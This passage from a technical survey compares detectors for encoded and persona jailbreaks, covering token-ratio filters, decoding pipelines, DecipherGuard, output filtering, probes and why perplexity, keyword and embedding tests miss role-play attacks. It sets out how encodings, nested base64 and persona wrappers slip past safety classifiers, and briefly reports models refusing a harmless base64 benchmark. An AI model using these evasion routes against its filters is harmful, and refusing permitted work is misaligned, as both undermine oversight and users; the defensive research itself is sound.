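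With a given tokenizer, the filter is equally accurate on base64, binary, Caesar and leetspeak. This is probably because it caught almost every prompt in these encodings, and nearly all its errors were false alarms on the same unencoded prompts. Since each comparison used equal numbers of encoded and original prompts, the false positive rate would then be twice the error rate, about 0.8% for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1.2% for Gemma's. If one prompt in 1,000 were encoded, a rate of 0.8% would produce about eight false alarms for every correct flag.

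Zychlinski and Kainan tuned the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, and they describe no separate test set. This probably made little difference, because they had a single number to tune and so many prompts. The choice of harmless prompts matters more. Well over half of them came from two datasets, one about a science display for museums and the other about the video game Dota 2.

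### Comparison with perplexity

Zychlinski and Kainan used three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to compute the perplexity of their prompts, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The values for original and encoded prompts overlapped, but plotting perplexity together with characters per token separated the two groups clearly. They show this in graphs and give no error rates for perplexity, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. One possible reason for the overlap is that a model can predict some encodings quite well, such as binary text, which has only a few possible continuations at each step.

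Counting tokens also takes less computation than measuring perplexity, which requires running a language model. The system has to tokenize every prompt anyway, and even a separate pass would take little time. *Token-Native Storage* (Shivendu, 2026) reports that tokenizing a 512-token passage took about 235 microseconds on one processor core.

### Encoded text inside an ordinary prompt

An average over the whole prompt can hide a short encoded passage. Suppose a user writes 190 tokens of English averaging 4.8 characters each, followed by 20 tokens of encoded text averaging 2.1. The whole prompt averages 4.5 characters per token, well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window. The filter computes the average for tokens 1 to 5, then for tokens 2 to 6, and so on, and flags any window that falls below the threshold. This also shows where the unusual text is.

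They illustrate the window with one example and report no error rate for it. False alarms are likely to be more common than with whole prompts, because each window is a separate chance for error and a 370-token prompt has 366 windows. Plain English can fall below the threshold in such a short window. In the middle of a sentence, a tokenizer typically treats a common word and the space before it as one token. The words "so I go to a" would then be five tokens and 13 characters, counting the space before "so", or 2.6 characters per token. Longer windows, or a rule that requires several low windows in a row, should reduce such errors but would miss shorter payloads.

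### Chinese, Arabic and other scripts

Text in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet can also have few characters per token. The filter was poor at distinguishing encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokenizer from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained mainly on English.

The second test decodes each token separately, adds up the lengths of the results, and divides the total by the length of the prompt. The ratio is exactly 1 for English, including English written in base64 or leetspeak. It can be higher for Chinese because UTF-8 stores a typical Chinese character as three bytes, which GPT-2's tokenizer often splits between tokens. A token that holds part of a character still decodes to at least one symbol, usually a placeholder. The Chinese greeting 你好吗 has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens, so its ratio is at least 2. A ratio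 above 1 indicates another script, so a detector can apply the characters-per-token threshold only to the remaining prompts.

This prevents false alarms on ordinary Chinese, but it also means that encoded Chinese isn't checked. Zychlinski and Kainan say they left out such attacks because they knew of no concrete evidence that they succeed.

### False alarms on code, keys and pasted data

None of the seven datasets consisted of source code or pasted files, so the accuracies above don't show how often the filter would flag programmers. A detector that scores well on one set of prompts can do poorly on another. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on data like its training data. The detector wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Those prompts were deliberately difficult,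 so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

With a recent tokenizer, source code seems fairly unlikely to be mistaken for encoded text. Shivendu's compression results imply a median of about 4.5 characters per token for Python with GPT-4o's tokenizer, close to the 4.8 for English. With r50k, an older OpenAI tokenizer, the median for Python is only about 2.1. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) found that tokenizers trained on more code split code into fewer tokens, which helps explain the difference. Roberts and colleagues also found that Python and essays had some of the highest ratios among eight kinds of text. However, Python was the only programming language in the Shivendu and Roberts results, and other languages or very compact code may have lower ratios.

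Access keys are a clearer problem, because secret scanners use the same statistic, characters per token, to find them. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, calls it token efficiency and gives the example of a made-up key with 24 characters in 22 tokens, or 1.1 characters per token. On a dataset of possible secrets from real software, a cutoff of 2.5 caught 98.6% of the real secrets, and 57.3% of the strings it selected were real. An entropy cutoff caught 70.4%, and 21.1% of its selections were real. The post used GPT-4's tokenizer, so its scores are not exactly comparable with Zychlinski and Kainan's, but 2.5 is lower than all four of their thresholds. A filter set to catch encoded prompts would almost certainly flag most keys as well.

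Users paste such strings into chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a search for secrets in WildCode, a collection of real conversations about programming. Patterns for keys and similar strings matched 1,380 conversations, and a manual check of 209 found real secrets in 111. Harmless prompts may also contain file fingerprints, identification numbers or images stored as base64. Nobody seems to have measured the filter's false positive rate on a realistic mixture of these.

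### Unusual text and harmful text

Even a perfect encoding detector would not separate jailbreaks from harmless encoded prompts. Zychlinski and Kainan made their "obfuscated" prompts by encoding ordinary ones, so most of the flags they counted as correct were on requests a chatbot could safely answer. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky and harmless prompts for each kind of encoding. Its harmless base64 example asks the model to decode and display "Hello World". A filter based on characters per token would probably flag the encoded string in both prompts of the pair.

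Language models used as detectors can make the same mistake. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on finding malicious software, describes a model that flagged a harmless package because it contained a base64 string, although the string held only harmless code.

Some safety classifiers miss harmful prompts when they are encoded. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly downloadable classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in 19 encodings. Neither blocked more than two of the 100 in any genuine cipher, and there was little evidence that either reacted to encoding as such. A separate test for encoded text would therefore give a system information that these classifiers don't provide.

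Zhang and colleagues also show why a test needs harmless prompts for comparison. WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful prompts in one encoding, but this is weak evidence of partial success because it also blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts on the same topics in plain English.

The surrounding text can help distinguish a key from a payload. In *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, GitHub reports that checking how a suspected secret was used in the rest of its file removed 75.76% of a set of confirmed false alarms. In a prompt, "Why does the server reject this key?" suggests that the string is a key, while "Decode this and follow the instructions" suggests a payload. Neither sentence proves what the string contains, so trying to decode a flagged string is better justified than blocking the prompt immediately.

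## Decoding payloads before inspection

A decoding stage tries to turn text that looks encoded back into ordinary language, then passes the result to a classifier. The classifier can then process "Who is the murderer?" instead of 28 characters of base64. Snort, a program that watches networks for attacks, does something similar. Its manual page *base64_decode and base64_data* describes an option that decodes any base64 it finds into a separate buffer, where other rules can search it.

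### The steps of a decoding stage

In outline, the stage works like this:

```
decode_and_inspect(prompt):
    text  = normalise(prompt)
    queue = [(text, 0)]        # a version of the prompt, and its depth
    seen  = {text}
    readable_versions = []

    while queue is not empty:
        version, depth = take the first item from queue
        if depth == MAX_DEPTH: continue
        for span in candidate_spans(version):
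            for decoder in DECODERS:
                result = decoder(span)
                if result is not valid text: continue
                new = version with span replaced by result
                if new in seen or size(seen) > MAX_SIZE: continue
                add new to seen
                add (new, depth + 1) to queue
                if result is readable: add new to readable_versions

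    return classify(prompt, readable_versions)
```

Normalising comes first because Unicode contains many near-duplicate characters. The wide "Ｈ" of Japanese typesetting is a different character from "H", and a standard conversion called NFKC replaces the wide form with the ordinary one. NFKC doesn't replace Cyrillic letters that look Latin, so a detector needs a separate table for those. Normalising also strips invisible characters such as zero-width spaces, which can split a word without changing how it looks. These characters can also carry a hidden message, so the detector should try to read them before deleting them. It should delete them only from its own copy of the prompt, because some emoji and some scripts, including Persian, need them.

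Normalising must not change the case of letters, because base64 is case-sensitive. "SGkh" decodes to "Hi!", but "sgkh" decodes to the bytes 178, 9 and 33, which are not valid text.

Tests such as pattern rules or characters per token pick out the candidate spans. Their boundaries matter for base64 because a decoder reads it in groups of four characters. If the span starts one character too early or too late, every group is wrong and the result is usually gibberish, so a detector can try all four starting points. Text in a Caesar cipher has no special characters to mark its boundaries, so the natural candidate is a whole sentence that isn't in any recognisable language.

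After each decoding attempt, the detector checks whether the result is valid text and whether a person could read it. The first check works well on longer spans because they rarely decode to printable text by chance. A random byte has about a 37% chance of being one of the 95 printable characters in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Four random base64 characters decode to three bytes, which are all printable about 5% of the time. With 16 characters, the chance is about 7 in a million.

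The two checks need to be separate because of nested encodings. Encoding "Hi!" twice in base64 gives "U0draA==". Decoding that once gives "SGkh", which is valid text but not English. The detector has to keep it and decode it again, even though there is no point in sending it to the classifier yet.

Finally, the classifier receives the original prompt and the readable versions, with each decoded passage in its original place. In the librarian example, this lets it assess the encoded question together with the librarian prompt around it.

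As with extra filters, every extra version is another chance for a false alarm, which is a good reason to discard unreadable results.

### Base64 by hand

To encode "Hi!", a computer starts with the number that stands for each character and writes it as eight bits.

| Character | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| H | 72 | 01001000 |
| i | 105 | 01101001 |
| ! | 33 | 00100001 |

Base64 joins three bytes into 24 bits and splits them into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 that stands for one character in the base64 alphabet: A to Z are 0 to 25, a to z are 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 are 52 to 61, and the plus sign and slash are 62 and 63.

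| Six bits | Number | Base64 character |
|---|---|---|
| 010010 | 18 | S |
| 000110 | 6 | G |
| 100100 | 36 | k |
| 100001 | 33 | h |

Base64 encodes "Hi!" as "SGkh". It splits the text into six-bit pieces that can cross character boundaries, so the "G" contains the last two bits of "H" and the first four of "i". A word's encoding therefore depends on whether it starts on the first, second or third byte of a group of three.

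| Text | Base64 | Part that depends only on "butler" |
|---|---|---|
| butler | YnV0bGVy | YnV0bGVy |
| the butler | dGhlIGJ1dGxlcg== | J1dGxlc |
| a butler | YSBidXRsZXI= | idXRsZX |

A publisher that wanted to block the word "butler" in base64 would have to search for all three strings in the last column. YARA, a tool malware analysts use to search files for patterns, automatically generates three strings for each phrase, trims the ends that depend on neighbouring characters, and searches for all three. However, trimming loses information, so one of the strings for "This program cannot" also matches an encoding of "Dhis program cannow".

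YARA cannot combine this search with its option to ignore capitals, because changing a letter's case changes the encoded text. The word "butler" can be capitalised in 64 ways. Covering them all in all three positions takes 160 different search strings, for just one word in one encoding. Decoding first is much simpler, because an ordinary search that ignores capitals can then find the word.

### The cost of nested encodings

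A user can encode a payload several times over, and the detector doesn't know which encodings came in which order. With ten decoders and a maximum depth of three, the number of possible decoding paths for a single span is

10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110

The time this takes depends on the decoders. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, measured a median of 0.2 milliseconds for base64 and 37 milliseconds for the Caesar cipher, which needs up to 25 shifts with a language check after each. 1,110 attempts would take about a fifth of a second at the base64 speed and 41 seconds at the Caesar speed.

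The full number of paths is a worst case. A hexadecimal decoder rejects any span that contains a letter after F, which ends that path. A Caesar decoder accepts any text, but two shifts in a row amount to one shift, so many of its results repeat earlier ones and the `seen` set discards them. Nesting also makes base64 payloads longer and so easier to spot. The murderer question has 20 characters in English, 28 after one round of base64, 40 after two and 56 after three. A rule that ignores strings under 32 characters would miss the first encoded version but not the second.

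Decoding base64 shortens text, but decompression can turn a small input into an enormous output, which is one reason to limit output size as well as decoding depth. If decoding reaches either limit, the system should record that part of the prompt was not inspected instead of treating the prompt as clean.

### When two decoders disagree

A detector can decode a span correctly by its own rules and still get a different result from the program that reads it. LevelBlue's *Impedance Mismatch and Base64* describes this problem in ModSecurity, a firewall that checks requests to websites. Two standards treat characters outside the base64 alphabet differently. PHP, the programming language behind many websites, skipped these characters, while ModSecurity's decoder did not allow them. Given "SG.kh", a decoder that skips them drops the full stop and returns "Hi!", but one that does not allow them fails.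 A firewall rule that searched the decoded text for a forbidden word could therefore miss it, while the website decoded the whole message.

Decoders also disagree about padding. GNUnet's *test suite base64.data* requires the decoder of Mbed TLS, a cryptography library, to accept "Yw==" as the letter "c" but to reject "Yw" without the equals signs. Incorrect padding occurs even in documents about security. In an AWS blog post on encoded prompts, one sample has an extra equals sign and another lacks the two it needs.

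LevelBlue's solution checked the characters first and rejected any value that contained an invalid one. That works when a specific field on a website should contain base64, but a prompt can contain anything. A prompt filter can instead run a strict decoder and a lenient one, and inspect both results if they differ. Running the extra decoders takes more computation.

A language model's decoding is harder to predict than PHP's, because the model follows no published decoding rules. A reader commenting on *Base64Bench*, a 2025 blog post about models' ability to use base64, points out that errors that make an ordinary decoder return gibberish may barely affect a model. A conventional decoder may therefore fail to recover some text that the model can.

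### DecipherGuard

Yang and colleagues developed DecipherGuard with Transurban, a toll-road company that uses a language model in its customer assistant. They added a decoding layer to Llama Guard 3, the publicly downloadable classifier, and then fine-tuned the classifier on jailbreaks.

The decoding layer first tries to read the whole prompt as base64. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, since requests in less common languages can also get past safety filters. Google's translation service translates any Zulu into English. If the prompt isn't in Zulu, the layer tries Caesar shifts one at a time until the language detector recognises English. The layer treats the prompt as a single unit and decodes it once, so it has no step for a base64 question that follows a paragraph of English, or for a payload with two layers of encoding.

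For the fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns,

new W = W + AB

where A has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and B has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, but A and B together contain only 65,536. Across the whole classifier, this meant training about 4 million numbers out of 8 billion, which took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. The training set consisted of 940 jailbreaks, each with "unsafe" as the correct answer.

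The test started with 1,879 harmful requests from four datasets, each put through ten jailbreak methods. Five methods were templates, including DAN; two disguised the request as a programming or dual-purpose task; and the other three were base64, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu. Testing used 80% of the resulting 18,790 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts were 2,000 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions.

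DecipherGuard caught 98.74% of the base64 prompts, compared with 2.55% for Llama Guard. It also caught 84.91% of the Caesar cipher prompts, compared with 4.84%, and 76.33% of the Zulu prompts, compared with 32.73%.

| Version | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both (DecipherGuard) | 94.05% | 1.1% |

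Yang and colleagues report false alarms only as part of a combined score, the square root of the true positive rate multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. The table's last column comes from solving that formula for the false positive rate. DecipherGuard flagged about 22 of the 2,000 harmless prompts, compared with two or three for Llama Guard.

Decoding alone improved the result by 18.6 percentage points with almost no increase in false alarms. But it can't make the classifier better at judging plain English, and Llama Guard caught only 81.64% of the harmful requests before anyone disguised them. Most of the other gains came from fine-tuning.

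After fine-tuning, decoding raised the jailbreak detection rate by less than two percentage points. The three encoded or translated kinds made up 30% of the test. Even if they accounted for every miss, the fine-tuned classifier caught at least 74% of them without decoding. It probably learned to treat such text as suspicious, since it's unlikely to have learned to read base64 from 940 examples. Ordinary instructions from Alpaca would rarely reveal whether it wrongly flags harmless text of this kind. A fairer test would include harmless prompts in base64 and Zulu.

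The training and test prompts also used the same ten jailbreak methods, and each harmful request appeared in ten versions. Unless Yang and colleagues kept all versions of a request together when they divided the data, about 40% of the requests in the test would also have appeared in training in some form. The results therefore show how well DecipherGuard handles known jailbreak methods, but give little evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

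### Checking the reply instead

*Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends the opposite approach of letting encoded prompts through to the model and checking its replies. Its main argument is that nobody can anticipate every encoding. A user might apply ROT13, then hexadecimal, then base64, or put an encoded passage between two ordinary sentences. AWS also expects that trying to decode everything would be slow and cause false alarms on product codes, technical documents and source code.

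If the publisher's chatbot answers an encoded question by naming the murderer in plain English, an output filter needs to recognise only the name. A chatbot that cannot decode the question won't reveal the name.

A user might also ask for the reply in base64. AWS's second layer of defence is a prompt filter that blocks requests for encoded replies. The decoding stage could also run on replies, with the same limits it has on prompts.

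AWS offers an optional ban on encoded text for customers who want stricter control. The ban exempts code snippets, web addresses and text that only discusses encodings. It still blocks harmless text: AWS's own example of a base64 string to block decodes to "Hello world".

AWS gives no test results for any of these defences. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, provide some evidence that output filters also miss a lot. They sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to three models chosen for their willingness to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the classifier in DecipherGuard, let through 34% of the prompts and 59% to 67% of the replies to those prompts. ShieldGemma, a smaller classifier from Google, let through 79% of the prompts and 83% to 90% of the replies. Some of the replies may have been harmless, so the reply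 figures are not miss rates. Each classifier judged replies only to prompts it had already let through, so the test provides little evidence about systems that use one classifier for prompts and a different one for replies.

Checking only the reply has other drawbacks. If the model can send emails or run programs, it may do harm before it writes its final reply, unless a filter also checks each action. The provider may also miss a user who tries dozens of encodings without success, although that pattern is a useful warning.

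Decoding everything is impractical, as AWS says, but a detector can decode a few common encodings quickly. Yang and colleagues' decoding layer added 37.7 milliseconds to the 333 that the fine-tuned classifier took, and the Caesar cipher accounted for nearly all of that addition. A sensible compromise is to decode base64, hexadecimal and a few simple ciphers to a depth of two or three, only in spans that look encoded, and to leave everything else to a filter on the reply.

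### Classifiers that read encodings themselves

A third option is to use a language model as the classifier and give it the encoded text directly. It would need no list of decoders, and it might handle damaged base64 the same way as the model it protects.

*Base64Bench* measured how well models can encode and decode Base64 without tools or step-by-step reasoning. Each model was tested on all 1,700 texts, which were of 34 kinds, from common words to long random keys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9% of its answers perfect, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5 with 65.8%. All three models are now well over a year old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6% when answers at least 95% similar to the correct one also counted. These scores probably understate how well such models would do as detectors, because a classifier rarely needs every letter to understand a request and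 English sentences are easier to decode than random keys.

However, models with about 8 billion parameters were nearly useless at the task, except on some common words. Many dedicated safety classifiers are that size or smaller, including Llama Guard 3, which caught few of the base64 prompts in Yang and colleagues' test. A model large enough to read base64 reliably would cost much more to run on every prompt. For base64, it is cheaper to run an ordinary decoder and give its output to a small classifier.

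Large models can also overreact to encoded text. The benchmark left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they either refused the task or set off Anthropic's output classifiers too often. None of the texts was a harmful request, though they included imitation passwords and keys, which may have contributed.

A probe avoids the cost of a second large model. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built one for Llama 3.3 70B, a model with about 70 billion parameters. They wanted a layer where a sentence produces similar activations in any language, so they gave each layer a score:

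score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

A layer scores highly if "Who is the murderer?" produces activations close to those for its French translation but far from those for a French sentence about tea. Layer 57 scored highest. Verma and colleagues trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using 2,800 English prompts and their translations. They treated 20 encodings, including base64, hexadecimal and Caesar shifts, as additional languages, and trained on only about half of all the languages.

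The probe's accuracy was 86.22% across 53 natural languages and 73.06% across the 20 encodings. The layer scores were also much lower for encodings, which suggests that the model represented their meaning less clearly. If the model can't decode an encoding, the probe may miss a harmful request written in it, but the model may also be unable to answer that request. The probe's failures should therefore partly overlap with the model's.

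The 73.06% figure may overstate how well the probe works. Its accuracy was sometimes fairly high on encodings in which the model could barely tell positive sentences from negative ones. Several of the test sets contained only harmful prompts, so a probe that tended to label any strange text harmful would score well on them. Verma and colleagues do not give a separate false positive rate for encoded prompts.

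The probe took 0.04 seconds, not counting the main model's own computation, to process a set of harmful prompts that took the fastest competing classifier 4.85 seconds.

### The limit on weaker filters

A filter that is much weaker than the model it protects cannot read everything the model can. In the test by Ball and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of jailbreaks in plain text but between 66% and 88% in five encodings. A better decoder or more training might fix those particular failures. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the first version of the same paper, proved that some failures of this kind are unavoidable if four assumptions hold:

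- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can send the model prompts and study its replies, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights when it is in use.
- The filter must accept nearly all harmless prompts from a large and varied supply, so it can't simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working at once.

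Under these assumptions, there are models for which someone can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they use may behave in a contrived way, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen with a real chatbot. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

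They also proved a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies to replies whose harm is very hard to judge, such as a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. AWS's design is therefore better justified for a chatbot that must not name a murderer than for one that gives complicated advice. In June 2026, NIST announced a different proof, by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

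In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion for everyday encodings, which a small filter can read with the right decoders. But the model can still read some encodings that the filter has no decoder for, including any that a user invents and explains in the same conversation.

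## Why surface features miss persona jailbreaks

Most persona jailbreaks are in ordinary English, so a decoding stage has nothing to decode. A detector can still search for telltale words, measure the prompt's length and perplexity, or compare its meaning with that of known jailbreaks. Each test catches some jailbreaks, but they all respond mainly to the persona, which many harmless prompts also contain.

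### Keywords and labels

The simplest test searches for words from a list. Many DAN prompts tell the model to put a label before its answers, and garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses, searches the reply for "[DAN]", "DAN:" or "DAN Mode enabled". It has similar short lists for other well-known personas, including "STAN:" and "DUDE:" for the related characters STAN and DUDE. Another list contains the heading that one version of developer mode puts above its output.

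Searching replies for persona labels suits a testing program, because the testers know which prompt they sent and which label to expect. It would be a poor way to monitor real users. A model playing the gossiping librarian could name the murderer without using any listed label. A label also shows only that the model adopted the requested format. A reply of "DAN: I can't help with that" would match, which may be why garak's documentation describes a match as a "possible jailbreak". Because the program searches for the string anywhere in the reply, a play with a character called JORDAN or TRISTAN could also match, since those names contain DAN and STAN.

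Keywords in the prompt cause similar problems. Many jailbreaks tell the model to ignore its instructions, but people also write "ignore my last message" when they have made a mistake. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that some trained detectors of prompt injection had learned to label prompts malicious because they contained words such as "ignore". It introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three such trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several safety classifiers on this set. Granite wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). ShieldGemma flagged none, but it also missed 79% of the jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' test.

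Words about harmful topics are no more reliable. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could ask about the same methods in nearly the same words.

A classifier that weighs thousands of words, rather than checking a short list, may still rely on words that don't indicate harm. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined one that used word frequencies in the model's replies. The classifier's strongest signs of a successful jailbreak included "start by", "here are" and "you should", which are just as common in recipes. It had learned to recognise instructions, whether or not they were harmful, so it raised false alarms on harmless advice and missed harmful replies in other styles.

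### Why fluent role play has normal perplexity

Perplexity became a popular test because of a different kind of jailbreak, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a forbidden request. The string usually looks like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 of these machine-made prompts, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000.

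Flagging prompts for high perplexity alone caused too many false alarms, particularly on short prompts and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made jailbreaks but none of the 23 written by people.

Part of the reason may be that machine-made jailbreaks outnumbered human-written ones by about 18 to 1, so learning to detect the human-written ones would have improved the classifier's training score very little. But more examples would probably not have helped much, because the human-written jailbreaks overlapped with ordinary prompts on both measurements. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that repeated the measurements, found that most human-written jailbreaks had a perplexity between 20 and 60.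 Ordinary prompts from a question-answering dataset mostly fell between 10 and 90.

This follows from what perplexity measures. In "You are a librarian who loves to gossip", each word is a fairly likely continuation of the words before it. The model that calculates perplexity has no reason to find the sentence strange, whatever the user plans to ask the librarian. The payload is usually an ordinary sentence as well. For a prompt made of two parts,

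ln P = (n₁ × ln P₁ + n₂ × ln P₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where P is the perplexity of the whole prompt, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the parts, and P₁ and P₂ are their perplexities, with the second part measured in the context of the first. Take a 15-token request with a perplexity of 10, followed by 28 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 25,000, which are close to the average values in the blog post's model. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,600. Now take a 500-token persona with a perplexity of 30, followed by a 20-token question with a perplexity of 60. The result is about 31, so the question has almost no effect.

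Measuring perplexity in a sliding window makes it easier to find gibberish at the end of a long prompt, but a persona jailbreak may have no unusual passage. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a windowed filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, including personas and hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The paper's 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks, repeat this test across six models. The choice of model should not affect a prompt's perplexity, so the number of records exaggerates the size of the test.

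Pratap and colleagues also tested a defence that deletes increasing amounts of text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. This can expose a plain harmful request in front of a gibberish suffix. With the fluent jailbreaks, the defence gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict, even after deleting up to half the text, so apparently no separate passage disguised the rest.

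Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that, for injections hidden in emails, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable sentences.

### Length divided by perplexity

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding filters to a chatbot, includes a test that treats *low* perplexity as suspicious. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* gives the rule as

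score = length of the prompt / perplexity of the prompt

with a flag for any score above 89.79. The highest scores therefore go to long, predictable texts, which is a fair description of many persona jailbreaks.

As a rough illustration of the rule, suppose length is measured in characters, a token averages 4.5 characters and the perplexity is 30. A developer-mode prompt of average length in JailbreakHub has 934 tokens, so it would score about 140 and the filter would flag it. Prompts from the Basic community, which contains the original DAN, average 426 tokens, and one of that length would score only about 64. But a teacher's 934-token instructions for a homework tutor would also score about 140 if they also had a perplexity of 30.

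NVIDIA took its jailbreaks and other prompts from several public collections and published the distribution of their scores.

| Score | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% score below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75% score below | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The test picks up a real difference, since the median jailbreak scored about 20 times as high as the median of the other prompts. Still, the highest score belonged to a prompt that wasn't labelled a jailbreak. The default threshold is the jailbreaks' mean score, which a few very high scores pull far above the median. At that threshold, the test catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 18.78 would catch between half and three quarters of the jailbreaks but also flag a quarter of the other prompts.

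At a base rate of 0.3%, roughly what Piet and colleagues found in WildChat, the default threshold would produce about 80 flags for every correct one. The score is therefore unsuitable for blocking prompts by itself, but a system could use it as one clue among several.

NVIDIA staff read the false positives and found some mislabelled jailbreaks and many "system-like prompts", which are instructions like those developers write to give a chatbot a role and rules. Persona jailbreaks take the same form. NVIDIA considers the test generally safe for applications that only answer simple questions, where users have little reason to write such instructions. It also warns of many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

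The toolkit has a separate test for gibberish, which flags a prompt if its beginning or end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. According to NVIDIA, this catches 49 of 50 machine-made jailbreaks and flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 jailbreaks, so catching 49 was guaranteed. The low false positive rate is more informative and shows how much easier gibberish is to detect than a persona.

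### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Unlike surface features such as spelling, embeddings should place "librarian" closer to "archivist" than to "barbarian". A detector could flag any prompt whose embedding is close to those of known jailbreaks, even if the wording is different.

Shen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt in JailbreakHub into a list of 384 numbers. They then reduced the lists to two dimensions and plotted them on a map, with prompts of similar meaning close together. Most jailbreaks fell near a region of ordinary prompts that the mapping software summarised with the words "game", "player", "user" and "story". The researchers read these ordinary prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character.

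The embedding measured a real similarity. A DAN jailbreak prompt and a prompt for an innkeeper in a fantasy game both give the model a name, a way of speaking and orders to stay in character. A detector that flags everything near the known jailbreaks would therefore flag many of the game prompts too.

The map shows that closeness in overall meaning is not enough for detection. Embeddings may still be useful, because compressing 384 dimensions into two loses a lot of information, and a trained classifier might find a difference in the full embeddings that isn't visible on the map.

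### One persona with two requests

People give chatbots personas for ordinary purposes such as games, language practice, interview preparation and fiction. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), developers train some models to take on roles, and role-play jailbreaks exploit that ability. A detector that treats every persona as an attack would block a feature the developer intended.

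The same persona can also introduce very different requests. Suppose two readers begin their messages to the publisher's chatbot with this paragraph:

> You are Mabel, who has run the village library for forty years. Stay in character and answer as she would.

One reader adds, "Which of the detective's books should I read first?" The other adds, "Which of the detective's suspects turns out guilty?" The publisher wants the chatbot to answer only the first question. If the chatbot refuses the second question without the persona but answers it as Mabel, a harmless persona has served as a wrapper.

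The two prompts have the same number of characters. Both are fluent, so their perplexities should be close, and the shared paragraph would make their embeddings similar. A keyword rule could match "guilty", but it would also flag a reader who asks whether Mabel feels guilty about reading at work, and it would miss a prompt that asked "Who did it?" instead.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses longer examples of the same kind. In one, a user tells the model that it is a novelist and asks for a chapter of a workplace drama in which colleagues discuss how to get home after drinking. The request inside the story is for advice on avoiding drunk driving. Another user could put a dangerous request in much the same frame, with the same claims about realism and fiction.

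A test that depends only on the persona cannot separate harmful from harmless uses of the same persona, whatever threshold it uses. If 1,000 users write the same novelist persona and 20 of them go on to ask for forbidden content, all 1,000 get the same score, so the test either flags everyone, including 980 users it should not, or flags no one and misses all 20.

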